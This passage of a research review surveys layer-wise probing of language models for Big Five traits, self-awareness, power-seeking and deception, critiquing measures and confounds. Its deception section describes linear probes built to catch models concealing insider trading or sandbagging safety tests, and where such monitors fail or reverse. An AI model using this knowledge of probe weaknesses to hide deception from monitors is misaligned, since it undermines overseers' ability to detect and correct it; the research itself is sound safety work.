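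The models differ more in onset depth when the threshold is stricter. Llama 2 7B Base and InternLM 7B Base both pass 75% of the ceiling in layers 4 to 7, but Llama 2 passes 95% in layers 8 to 11, while InternLM doesn't until layers 24 to 27. Scores also don't always rise steadily with depth. In Qwen 2.5 7B Base, V-information is 0.98 in layers 4 to 7, drops to 0.92 in layers 8 to 15, and recovers to 1.07 in layers 20 to 23. So for some base models, a researcher could defend either an early or a late onset.

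The paper also reports that most instruct models score 1% to 3% higher than their base versions in the middle and upper layers. For Llama 3.1 8B in layers 12 to 15, the typical probability is 0.98 for the base version and above 0.99 for the instruct version. Both probes are nearly always right, so they differ mostly in confidence.

The larger problem is that the prompt names the trait, so a probe could get every label right just by detecting which of three words is in the system prompt. Information about that word can reach the last token only through attention, so the curve may show how quickly attention moves it there and little about personality. A control that replaced the trait names with three unrelated words, such as the names of colours, would show how much of the rise is specific to traits.

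Harada and Hamada avoided this problem by putting the same list of all five trait names in every prompt. Each prompt also contained one of the 60 questionnaire statements and an instruction to answer with exactly one of the names. Because the list never changed, it alone could not reveal the label, and the probe had to pick up something from the statement.

In the instruct versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, the probe's accuracy rose steeply and was high by a relative depth of about 0.2, which is layer 6 or 7 in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy then stayed high through the last layer. In Llama 3 8B, it peaked at layer 16.

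The probe was tested by leave-one-out cross-validation, training on 59 statements and testing on the remaining one each time, so every accuracy is based on only 60 test results. If the probe gets 54 right, its accuracy is 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.80 to 0.95. Each trait has just 12 statements, so 11 right answers would give an interval of 0.65 to 0.99. With intervals this wide, layer 16 may well be no better than layer 10 or layer 25.

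Leave-one-out testing also makes the early rise look somewhat steeper than it is. Removing one statement leaves its trait with 11 training examples, while each of the others has 12. A probe with no useful information therefore slightly favours the other four traits and scores below the 0.20 expected from guessing. Neither this bias nor the small sample is likely to explain a plateau that begins at a similar depth in four different models. However, all four were tested on the same 60 statements, so a peculiarity of the questionnaire would affect all of them.

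Harada and Hamada also looked at single neurons, the numbers that an MLP computes before it writes to the residual stream. For each trait, they ranked every MLP neuron in Llama 3 8B by how reliably its value was higher for that trait's statements than for the rest. The top 1,000 neurons clustered in two bands, layers 6 to 11 and layers 16 to 19 (relative depths of about 0.19 to 0.34 and 0.50 to 0.59).

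The model has about 459,000 such neurons, and with 12 statements per trait, some of the top 1,000 will be there by chance. But those neurons should be spread fairly evenly over the layers, so chance is a poor explanation for the bands. The probe is already close to its plateau at layer 6, where the lower band starts, so many of the selective neurons may be responding to trait information that earlier layers added to the residual stream rather than producing it.

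### Why distances point to the final third

Cintas and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B Instruct, Granite 7B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct statements such as "I rudely insist on having things done my own way", without asking the models to answer a question or adopt a personality. For each trait, the researchers sampled 100 matching and 100 non-matching statements. They reduced the activations to their principal components, the few directions along which the activations vary most, and measured how far apart the two groups lay. In all three models, the distance between the groups' centres was greatest somewhere in layers 20 to 31. This result is the main basis for placing personas in the final third of the layers.

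Of their four measures, only that distance grows when the activations merely get longer. The silhouette score, which allows for scale, had these values at layers 1 and 31:

| Trait | Llama 3 8B | Granite 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.50 → 0.79 | 0.42 → 0.61 | 0.37 → 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 → 0.81 | 0.56 → 0.63 | 0.24 → 0.17 |
| Extraversion | 0.58 → 0.79 | 0.53 → 0.62 | 0.46 → 0.33 |
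| Neuroticism | 0.58 → 0.80 | 0.49 → 0.64 | 0.39 → 0.20 |
| Openness | 0.60 → 0.80 | 0.49 → 0.99 | 0.42 → 0.24 |

In Llama 3 and Granite, separation improves from layer 1 to layer 31 even after allowing for the scale of the activations. In Mistral, the silhouette and Davies-Bouldin scores worsen for all five traits, although the distance between the centres grows by a factor of between 48 and 67. The Calinski-Harabasz score improves modestly for every trait except agreeableness. The late peak in distance in Mistral is therefore mostly due to growth in the activations.

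Even the scores that allow for scale are hard to reconcile with other results in the paper. Silhouettes of 0.50 to 0.64 at layer 1 of Llama 3 would mean that the matching and non-matching statements hardly mix there, yet Cintas and colleagues say the groups overlap considerably in the initial layer. At layer 31 of the same model, the distance between centres is nearly the same for all 14 personas, between 26.8 and 28.2, whether the statements concern agreeableness, moral nihilism or immigration. When the researchers split the layer-31 activations into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that doesn't use the labels, its precision for neuroticism was only 0.63 (guessing gives about 0.5), though k-means should easily find two groups with a silhouette of 0.80.

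One possible explanation is that the scores partly describe a split that has nothing to do with the traits, such as whether a statement ends in a full stop. A split like that would look much the same in all 14 datasets. The paper describes the scores as comparisons between the labelled groups, so this is a guess, but the silhouettes are weak evidence until someone checks it. (The 0.99 for openness in Granite is odd in its own right. The distance between centres there is 2,074, against 17 to 19 for the other four traits, which suggests a few enormous activation values.)

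A second method in the same paper, Deep Scan, gives firmer results. It searches for the set of activation values that are most unusual in statements matching a trait compared with non-matching ones, then uses those values to pick out matching statements in a test set. At layer 1 of Llama 3, 51% of the statements it picked were agreeable, no better than chance, and it found only 25% of the agreeable ones. At layer 31, both figures were above 99%. The figures rose similarly for conscientiousness and openness.

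These two results show that the traits become detectable somewhere between layer 1 and layer 31, but not whether this happens in the final third. A trait that became readable at layer 6 and stayed readable would give the same results as one that first became readable at layer 25.

### The 70B model

Of the four groups, only Frising and Balcells studied a large model, in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*. They put a fictional character's self-description in the system prompt of Llama 3.3 70B and followed it with one of ten ordinary requests. Some requests, such as describing a difficult decision, left room for personality to show, while others, such as a question about the primary colours, left very little. They then used regression to find a direction for each trait at each of the 80 layers.

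The researchers ran a second test to check that the directions captured more than the questionnaire behind the scores. They prompted the model to respond in keeping with an adjective that personality research associates with the high or low end of a trait, then projected the activation at the last token onto that trait's direction. The projections clearly separated high adjectives from low ones for all five traits, and the separation was best in what the paper calls the middle to late layers.

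The paper plots the results for each layer and trait as curves, but its text gives no accuracies and names no best layer. The result is therefore too coarse to show whether accuracy for extraversion, for example, peaks at layer 40 or layer 65. It also covers only where accuracy peaks, which can be many layers after a trait first becomes readable.

Some information about the traits may be present much earlier. Frising and Balcells found that directions from their three token positions already agreed at layer 18, a relative depth of 0.23, where directions for different traits also overlapped little. The three regressions would have been unlikely to agree if the activations at that layer contained nothing about the traits. But all three used the same characters, so anything else those characters have in common could also produce agreement.

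The same comparison helps explain why distance and probing can give different results. Frising and Balcells also computed the direction along which the activations varied most, without using the trait scores. At the last prompt token, this direction was nearly perpendicular to the trait directions. The activations therefore differed most in something other than personality, even though a regression could still find the traits.

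Cintas and colleagues first kept only the directions of greatest variation, which covered 66% to 90% of the variance. In an early layer, the vector of a statement's last token still depends heavily on which word it is, so a faint trait signal could easily be in the discarded part or have little effect on the distances in what remains. A probe trained on labels can ignore the larger differences and use the faint signal. The trait would then seem to separate only in later layers, where it has become one of the main differences between the activations, although a probe could have read it much earlier.

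### Does recognition come early and expression late?

Harada and Hamada noted that their result conflicted with those of Cintas and colleagues and Ju and colleagues. They suggested that early layers might be enough for their own model, which only had to recognise which trait a statement was about. They saw the other two studies as concerning the personality a model shows in its replies, which might depend on later layers.

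The four studies don't fit the idea that language models recognise traits in early layers and express them in later ones, though the idea is plausible. Cintas and colleagues tested recognition, since their models read statements without writing replies or adopting a persona, yet traits became readable later than in the other three studies. Ju and colleagues tested expression by asking for a personality, and their probes recovered 80% of the available information in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by layers 4 to 7, at about the depth where Harada and Hamada's plateau begins.

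The papers also use different words for overlapping depths. Ju and colleagues describe V-information as rising rapidly in "the middle layers (approximately layers 5–12)", which in a 32-layer model means relative depths of 0.16 to 0.38. Harada and Hamada call a rise that ends at 0.2 early. The ranges differ partly because of the choice of score, since V-information can keep rising after accuracy has levelled off.

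The best evidence that the choice of measure affects the answer comes from comparisons within a single study, where the task and the activations stay the same. Harada and Hamada computed silhouette scores for the five traits on two-dimensional maps of their activations. These scores tended to fall in the later layers of Llama 3 8B, while the probe's accuracy on the same activations stayed high. Judged by the maps alone, the traits would have seemed clearest in the early layers and blurred later. In Mistral 7B, Cintas and colleagues' distance and silhouette scores moved in opposite directions. Results also differ between the two studies, as silhouette scores for the Big Five in Llama 3 8B Instruct fall with depth in Harada and Hamada's study but rise in Cintas and colleagues'.

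The maps are themselves a weak measure. Harada and Hamada made them with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbouring points together but which distorts larger distances. The falling silhouette scores therefore don't prove that the traits become less distinct, but they do show that the choice of measure can easily reverse the apparent trend.

Differences in measurement don't explain everything, because the tasks also differ. Harada and Hamada's prompt includes the same question that the probe has to answer, so gathering the relevant information at the last token helps the model respond. When Llama 3 8B processes a bare statement such as "I am cold and aloof" on its own, it only has to predict the next word, and any judgement about agreeableness might form in a later layer or less distinctly.

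The labels also mean different things. The questionnaire has statements from both ends of each trait, and Harada and Hamada give them the same label. "Is compassionate, has a soft heart" and "Is sometimes rude to others" both count as agreeableness. Their probe can therefore identify which trait a statement is about without distinguishing agreeable people from disagreeable ones. Cintas and colleagues instead compare kind statements with unkind ones. Earlier layers might well encode that a sentence is about how someone treats other people, and later layers whether they treat them well, especially if the sentence contains a negation.

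In models of 6B to 8B parameters, the probes can identify from early layers which trait a prompt is about or asks for. But none of the four studies reports the first layer at which a linear probe can distinguish the high end of a trait from the low end. Cintas and colleagues have suitable data but ran their detection method at only two depths, and Frising and Balcells report only where separation is best.

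None of these studies has properly tested the idea that expression comes late. Ju and colleagues read the activations before the first word of the reply, with the name of the trait in the prompt. A direct test would use the same model and the same kind of probe for both reading and expressing a trait. For example, Llama 3 8B could first read agreeable and disagreeable statements, then write replies without any trait word in the prompt, which human raters would sort into agreeable and disagreeable. The results would support Harada and Hamada's explanation if a probe on the replies needed many more layers to reach 90% of its best score than a probe on the statements.

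### Does agreeableness differ from the other traits?

Harada and Hamada counted trait-selective neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B. Neurons selective for agreeableness were already plentiful in the earliest layers, whereas those for neuroticism and openness were sparse at first and became more common in the middle and later layers. The researchers link this pattern to instruction tuning, which rewards cooperative answers, but they examined only instruct models and so could not check this against a base model.

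A simpler explanation is the wording of the questionnaire. Most of its agreeableness statements contain the word "others", as in treating others with respect or finding fault with others, and hardly any of the statements for other traits do. A neuron that responds to that one word would rank high for agreeableness, and signals about individual words are easiest to find in early layers. The openness statements concern art, ideas and imagination, and no single word appears in as many of them.

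Taken at face value, Cintas and colleagues' scores suggest instead that agreeableness emerges latest. At layer 1, it has the lowest silhouette score of the five traits in Llama 3 and Granite, and the second lowest in Mistral. In Llama 3 it then gains 0.29 by layer 31, compared with 0.18 to 0.21 for the other traits, and ends up level with them. But its layer-1 score in Llama 3 varied between samples with a standard deviation of 0.07, and the doubts about what these silhouettes measure apply here too. Deep Scan performed poorly at layer 1 for all three traits tested there, and agreeableness did not stand out from the others.

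At layer 31 of Llama 3, the last layer, Deep Scan found 99.8% of the agreeable statements but only 76% of the neurotic ones. The k-means results show a similar difference. For agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, precision averaged about 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.37, as would happen if five runs in six were perfect and the sixth found the right clusters but swapped their names. For neuroticism, precision averaged 0.63 with a standard deviation of only 0.03, so the algorithm was consistently splitting the statements by something other than the trait. Neurotic statements may vary more among themselves, since the trait covers anger as well as anxiety and sadness. These results don't show where neuroticism first becomes readable, because they measure only how distinct it is at one layer.

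The other two studies don't settle the matter. Ju and colleagues report V-information for their three personalities together. Their t-SNE plots for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct place extraversion between agreeableness and neuroticism in the middle layers, but t-SNE, like UMAP, does not reliably preserve distances between groups. Frising and Balcells found clean separation for every trait and did not distinguish the traits by depth.

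*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* and *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) also differ on how the traits relate to each other. In the first, Frising and Balcells describe five nearly perpendicular directions. The second looks for a low-dimensional space that holds the trait directions, then chooses a layer for each trait. Near-perpendicular directions are weaker evidence of independence than they might seem, because five random directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular. The cosine between any two would typically be about 0.01 in size, where 0 means exactly perpendicular. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* chooses its layers for steering, so they show where an intervention works best for each trait, which may not be where the trait first becomes readable.

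There is no good evidence that agreeableness becomes readable at a different depth from the other Big Five traits. One study used only 12 statements per trait, and another had contradictory early-layer results. All four studies could easily have missed a real difference of three or four layers in an 8B model.

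## Where do power-seeking, self-awareness and related dispositions appear?

Anthropic's model-written evaluations also cover dispositions that concern AI safety researchers more than agreeableness does, such as seeking power, resisting shutdown and knowing that one is an AI. Fewer layer curves exist for these dispositions than for the Big Five. Some of the layers named in papers come from a sweep across layers, but others come from a rule of thumb or an earlier paper about a different model.

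### What "self-awareness" means

In Anthropic's collection, self-awareness means answering questions about oneself correctly. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) used 2,500 such questions about a model's nature, training, abilities and deployment, each with two lettered answers. A model can do well on them just by learning facts about language models.

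In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) studied the voice a model uses to talk about itself. Some replies contain disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI", while others claim feelings or wonder about things. Only the wording matters here, not whether it is accurate.

*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) uses "self-awareness" to mean an internal signal of whether the model is about to recall a fact correctly. Its prompts are about films, songs, cities and footballers, and never mention the model.

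A model could correctly say that it is an AI, disclaim feelings in every conversation, and still have no internal sign that it is about to name the wrong film director. A claim that self-awareness appears at some layer therefore means little without the test behind it. (Some researchers also count a model's recognition that it is being tested, for which *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found peaks as early as layer 2 or 3 in two models.)

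### An early comparison in Llama 2 7B

An informal one-day experiment from 2023 compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version. It used Anthropic's questions on self-awareness, agreeableness, power-seeking, survival instinct and myopia (a preference for immediate reward). The experimenter ran each question twice, once with the answer that matched the trait and once with the other. The difference between the mean activations at the answer token gave a trait vector for every layer.

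The experimenter compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Within a model, the vectors changed direction a lot until about layer 11 of 32 (a relative depth of 0.34) and more smoothly after that. This held for myopia in the base model and self-awareness in the chat model, among others. Similarity between the base and chat vectors started near 1, fell, and for some traits rose back to about 0.9 around layer 11. After that, the two models' vectors became less similar.

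The experimenter hypothesised that by about layer 11 the model has extracted the high-level information it needs to describe the trait, and that later layers mostly preserve it. The smoothness is weak evidence for this, because it could partly result from growth in the vectors. If a trait vector has length 1 and the next layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 1, the cosine between the old and new vectors is 0.71. If the trait vector already has length 10, the same addition gives a cosine of 0.995. Later layers tend to make larger additions, so growth may not explain the whole effect, but it would cause some smoothing even if the model had not extracted this information by layer 11.

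The renewed agreement between base and chat is harder to dismiss, since growth alone gives no reason for two models' vectors to become more similar. A separate result in Llama 2 also points to this part of the model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) steered survival instinct best at layer 11 and six other behaviours best at layers 12 and 13. But the 2023 experiment didn't measure how accurately the vectors classified new examples at each layer, so it doesn't show where any of the traits first appears.

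### Signals of whether the model knows a fact

Tamoyan and colleagues report accuracy curves for linear probes trained at each layer to predict whether a model knows a fact. They gave models unfinished sentences such as "The director of the movie Inception is" and trained the probes on the last token, before the model had produced any of the answer.

The researchers labelled a fact as known if more of the correct answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most likely predictions than among the least likely 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten in the opposite case.

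In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, accuracy rose sharply and levelled off at about layer 5, a relative depth of 0.19. It peaked at around 0.82 and dipped slightly in the last three layers. In Pythia 12B, which has 36 layers, accuracy rose more slowly and steadily.

The two curves have different floors. Gemma had 7,380 known facts and 7,268 forgotten ones, so always giving the commoner label is right about half the time. Pythia had only 0.46 known facts for every forgotten one, so a probe that always answers "forgotten" is right in 1/1.46, or 68%, of cases. The overall test results were:

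| Model | Accuracy | Always giving the commoner label | Gain | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.820 | 0.509 | 0.311 | 0.896 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.794 | 0.674 | 0.120 | 0.846 |

The models are nearly equal in accuracy, but Gemma's signal looks more than twice as strong when measured by gain over the floor. AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common each label is, is 0.05 higher for Gemma. The different floors also affect the layer curves. Pythia's accuracy has much less room to rise above its floor, so random errors of the same size would make the layer where its signal first appears harder to identify than Gemma's.

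Tamoyan and colleagues also followed Pythia 1.4B through training. Before training, the probes did no better than the floor at any layer, so the signal depends on what the model has learned. Later in training, middle layers scored best on the examples used to fit the probes, and upper layers on new ones. For the finished model, the average gain on new examples was only 0.028, so small changes in the scores could alter the ranking of its layers.

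The probe may also be detecting which kind of fact a sentence is about, which is simpler than self-knowledge. A model that has learned nothing about a film could still have the right release year among its 500 most likely predictions, because there are few plausible years, but it would be much less likely to have the director's surname there. A probe could then score well by telling such kinds of fact apart. Tamoyan and colleagues dropped templates that produced obvious artefacts of this sort and kept four kinds of fact per category, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Accuracy in Gemma barely changed when they put quotation marks around the name, but it fell from 0.82 to 0.65 when they put other facts about the same film or person before the sentence.

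### The voice that the chat template switches on

Instruct models normally receive text in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Maczan removed it from eight instruct models of 1B to 9B parameters and asked them questions such as what it feels like to be them. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the replies:

| | Base model | Instruct, no template | Instruct, with template |
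|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Replies that claim experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

The same weights therefore produce quite different self-descriptions depending on the formatting. In three of the models, Maczan computed a difference-in-means direction for disclaimers and added it at the middle layer. In Llama 3.1 8B without the template, this raised the disclaimer rate from 0.33 to 0.53, almost exactly the rate with the template. Random directions of the same length had little effect in Llama and Gemma. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a random direction cut disclaimers by 25 percentage points, which Maczan could not explain, so the result for Qwen is less certain.

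Probes at the middle layer also detected the voices, with an average AUROC of 0.82 for disclaimers and 0.81 for claims of experience. But Maczan studied only the middle layer (15 in Llama 3.1 8B, 13 in Qwen and 20 in Gemma 2 9B). The voices can be detected and changed there, but they may be just as easy to detect at layer 8 or layer 28.

The finding matters for any sweep that compares base and instruct models, as the Llama 2 experiment did. If the base model gets plain text and the instruct model gets a formatted chat, a researcher could easily mistake an effect of formatting for an effect of training, at any layer. Maczan averaged the middle-layer activations in each condition and drew a line from the base model to the instruct model with its template. The instruct model without the template lay on average 38% of the way along this line, so by this rough measure the template accounts for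 more of the difference than the instruct training does.

### Power-seeking

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) was the first well-known attempt to read power from a model's activations. The researchers used scenarios that people had ranked by the amount of power involved, covering ten kinds of power, including coercive, economic and political. They gave the model each scenario with a prompt about how much power it contained. They then paired the scenarios, subtracted the activations for one from those for the other, and took the direction along which these differences varied most as the "reading vector" for power.

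The vector reached an accuracy of 72.5%, the lowest of five concepts. The others were utility (81.0%), morality (85.0%), risk (90.7%) and probability (92.6%). All five scores measure recognition of a concept in a text, not whether a model acts on it.

Zou and colleagues recognised this difference. To monitor a model's own inclination, they found it better to derive the vector from replies that the model wrote under contrasting instructions. In a 33B model, the power indicator rose as the model considered threatening children with a gun for money. A similar indicator for immorality also rose at the words "use the gun" in harmless text, and they warned that it might not reliably track intent. These results don't locate power-seeking at a particular depth.

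Elcock and colleagues ran a newer sweep on four instruct models of 1.7B to 8B parameters. They used Anthropic's questions on power-seeking, self-awareness, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown) and coordination with other AI systems, along with three other sets of examples. For each question, they compared the activations for two opposite answers and measured how well a linear direction separated them at each layer.

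Elcock and colleagues could read all the concepts from intermediate layers. How well the concepts separated, and at which layers, varied with both the model and the concept, so they chose a separate layer for each combination. This is the most direct evidence available on power-seeking, and it is evidence against dispositions of this kind sharing a single layer, or even a single relative depth. It doesn't show power-seeking consistently appearing in earlier or later layers than self-awareness.

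They also found that the separation at the chosen layer was related to behaviour. They trained the models further on mathematics or programming, then compared changes in the distance between the two groups' average activations with changes in the models' answers. For power-seeking the correlation was −0.95, the strongest of the seven. The minus sign may come from how they scored the behaviour, as they suggest. It can't mean, as they also suggest, that the direction encodes the absence of power-seeking, because the distance between two averages is the same whichever one is subtracted from the other. The correlation does not show whether one change caused the other.

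*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) trained probes in Gemma 4 for four motives: competitive, individualistic, prosocial and duty-based. It tested every third layer from layer 6 on, and counted a layer as usable only if it passed a set of checks that included the probe's AUROC on held-out texts. In the instruct model, the competitive and individualistic motives were usable at layers 27 to 45, the prosocial motive at layers 33 to 45, and the duty-based motive as early as layer 15. In the base model, the competitive motive was usable only at layers 27 and 45.

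Different motives may therefore appear at different depths within one model, and instruct training may widen the range of layers in which they are readable. But the first layer to pass several checks is not the same as the first layer at which a probe can read the motive. The sweep also took readings only every three layers, so the gap between self-interested and prosocial motives is just two steps.

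Other work on power and self-preservation has chosen its layers based on earlier research. One experiment gave a 32B Qwen coding model a power-seeking character by training only layers 41 and 53 of 64. The experimenter started from Anthropic's work on persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as malice and sycophancy. That work found its strongest effects at layer 20 of 28 in a 7B Qwen model, a relative depth of 0.71. The same depth in the 64-layer model is about layer 46, and the experimenter chose one layer on each side of it.

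This assumes that the useful layer stays at the same relative depth in a model more than twice as deep, and that a layer suited to malice or sycophancy also suits power-seeking. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) likewise took layer 20 from the persona vectors work for its self-preservation vector, though it also checked neighbouring layers. Layers chosen this way are reasonable starting points for an experiment, but they shouldn't count as further evidence that such dispositions sit in the last third of a model.

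### Deception

Deception has received much more attention, partly because a reliable lie detector would help monitor AI systems. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested whether simple probes could catch Llama 3.3 70B concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on safety tests. They trained one probe on responses given under instructions to be either honest or deceptive, and another on simple role-play scenarios. AUROC on their tests was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

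Their probe for opposite instructions reads layer 22 of 80, a relative depth of 0.28. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) replicated the probe and found that the choice of layer depends heavily on the data used to make it. The paper's ordinary validation procedure picked layer 4, while selection based on role-play picked the original layer 22. The training prompts openly tell the model to be honest or deceptive, so a probe on the first few layers could probably pass an easy validation test just by detecting the instruction.

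On five of the replication's tests, the two layers gave these AUROC scores:

| Test | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Layer 22 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

The probe's average score is almost the same at layer 4 (0.54) and layer 22 (0.52), but the scores on individual tests are very different. At layer 4 they stay near chance. At layer 22 the probe works well on two tests but scores 0.17 on test E, where it usually ranks the examples in the wrong order. Reversing the probe's direction would give 0.83 on that test, so the activations do differ along the direction, but it evidently doesn't track deception in general.

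*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) found a similar reversal in the same model. On one dataset of lies, a probe scored 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. These scores are weak evidence that deception becomes readable between the two layers, because a reversed probe would have scored 0.891 at layer 20, and the paper's random comparisons reached 0.926 at layer 40, almost as high as the probe. The mean over five datasets is more informative. The same recipe averaged 0.682 at layer 20 and 0.778 at layer 40, a smaller advantage for the middle of the model.

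The chosen layer also moves a great deal between models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used the same dataset of opposite instructions that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used, but swept every layer of two Qwen models. It tried ten wordings of the instruction at each layer, so its best result for the 64-layer model is the highest of 640. The selected layers from these studies are:

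| Source | Model | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 22 of 80 | 0.28 |
| *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ten probes | Llama 3.3 70B | 18 to 36 of 80, counted from 0 | 0.24 to 0.46 |
| *The Geometry of Lies* | Llama 3.3 70B | 40 of 80 | 0.50 |
| *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* | A 32-layer model | 12 of 32 | 0.38 |
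| *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* | Qwen3 VL 8B | 20 of 36 | 0.56 |
| *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* | Qwen3 32B | 47 of 64 | 0.73 |

Even within a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, the ten probes in the replication fall into two groups, five at layers 18 to 22 and five at layers 31 to 36. The two groups had different training data, so their probes learned to detect different things.

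The type of probe also matters. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would answer "True" or "False" when told to deceive. At layer 15, logistic regression was right 70% of the time, with a standard deviation of 6 points. A probe designed to separate a statement's truth from whether it contains a negation was right 80% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. This second probe's accuracy was 73% at layer 13 and 79% at layer 22, so most of the visible rise came before layer 15 and accuracy then levelled off. The logistic regression scores were too noisy to identify a best layer.

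Some researchers no longer choose a single layer. The deception probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026) read six layers spread between relative depths of 0.3 and 0.9. This suits a monitoring system, which only has to detect lies, but it doesn't show which layer has the clearest signal.

### Are these dispositions deeper than personality traits?

There is too little evidence to say where these dispositions appear. Factual self-awareness first appears in Gemma 2 2B at a depth of about 0.19, close to the 0.2 where Harada and Hamada's probes for the Big Five plateaued. The layers chosen for deception range from 0.24 to 0.73, and the Big Five are also readable throughout that range. For power-seeking, Elcock and colleagues found that the best layer depends on the model, and none of the other studies measured an onset.

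A later peak for power-seeking would be hard to interpret because the test texts differ. Questions about power-seeking often describe a situation and offer two answers, whereas a typical personality item is as short as "I am cold and aloof". The model may need more layers to process the longer text. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* selected layer 12 of 32 for deception but layer 20 for recognising high-stakes situations, where the probe's AUROC was 0.949. The paper suggests that complexity may explain the gap, since its deception examples were single statements with a median of six tokens, while its high-stakes examples described whole situations and had a median of 58.

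Anthropic's collection makes it possible to avoid this problem, because its one-sentence statements about wanting power have the same format as its statements about agreeableness. A layer sweep of both sets in one model, using the same token and the same kind of probe, would compare the traits under nearly the same conditions.

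## Is the probe reading the trait or something that accompanies it?

A linear probe learns whatever best separates its two groups of training examples. If agreeable statements also differ from disagreeable ones in vocabulary or format, the probe can score well on that difference alone. Such a difference is called a confound. In a layer sweep, a confound can change the shape of the curve as well as its height, because different kinds of information become readable at different depths. For example, single words are easiest to read in the first layers, so a probe that relies on them makes a trait seem to appear early.

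### Shortcuts a probe can take

Many researchers create their two groups of training examples by giving the model opposite instructions, so the probe can learn to detect the instruction instead of the trait. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, started from the honest and deceptive instructions that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used. The model reads the same part of a factual statement after each instruction, so any difference the probe learns comes from the instruction. That difference may be an intention to deceive or just a trace of the word "deceptive".

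The probe may also be detecting topic instead of the trait. If the power-seeking statements are about influence and control and the others are about gardening, it can tell them apart by topic alone. Comparing them with statements that decline power, such as "I would rather someone else was in charge", prevents this because both sets are then about power.

Social desirability is harder to remove. Most people approve of kindness, diligence and calm, so a direction that separates good things from bad would also separate the high and low ends of several Big Five traits. Language models do seem to have such general directions. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained to predict which tasks a model would choose. The same probe also separated true statements from false ones, although it was never trained to do so.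 The average scores for true and false statements were about 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma 3 27B and 1.27 in Qwen 3.5 122B. If the scores follow bell curves, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82. To rule out desirability, a dataset needs unattractive agreeable statements ("I let people walk all over me") and attractive disagreeable ones ("I tell my friends when they are wrong").

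In multiple-choice datasets, a probe can score well by detecting the answer letter instead of the trait. Suppose 70% of the answers that match a trait are labelled A and 70% of the others are labelled B. A probe on the answer token then scores 0.70 at layer 0 just by telling the two letters apart. Running every question with the answers in both orders removes the problem.

### When one word gives the answer away

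A classifier can separate Anthropic's agreeableness statements "It is important to be kind" and "I am cold and aloof" by vocabulary alone. A bag-of-words classifier adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order. If "kind" has a weight of 1, "cold" and "aloof" each have −1, and every other word has 0, the two statements score 1 and −2, and both are classified correctly. But "I see no point in being kind" also scores 1, so the classifier would get it wrong.

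Suppose that 70% of the statements in a dataset contain a telltale word like these, and the other 30% can be classified only from the whole sentence. A probe that detects only the telltale words gets the 70% right and guesses the rest, for an accuracy of 0.85. It can reach this accuracy at layer 0 if the activations are averaged over all tokens. If they are taken from a full stop at the end of each statement, accuracy starts at 0.50 and climbs to 0.85 over the first few layers, which on a plot looks just like a trait emerging.

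If accuracy eventually reaches 0.97, the halfway point between guessing (0.5) and that final accuracy is 0.735. Vocabulary alone can explain an onset defined by this threshold, because the word-only score is 0.85. The halfway point between 0.85 and 0.97 is 0.91, which the probe can pass only by using more than the words. An onset defined by this higher threshold could easily come several layers later.

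The words are still evidence of the trait, since someone who calls kindness important may well be agreeable. But the early part of the curve would look much the same for any trait that word choice reveals equally well.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's score comes from memorising words. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using a set of 45 tags. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. Nothing in the language could have taught ELMo these tags, so the probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

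| Probe | ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The neural network is no better than the linear probe on the real task but much better at memorising, which is a good argument for linear probes. The two linear rows matter more for layer sweeps, because layer 1 has higher accuracy but layer 2 has higher selectivity, so which layer looks best depends on the score used.

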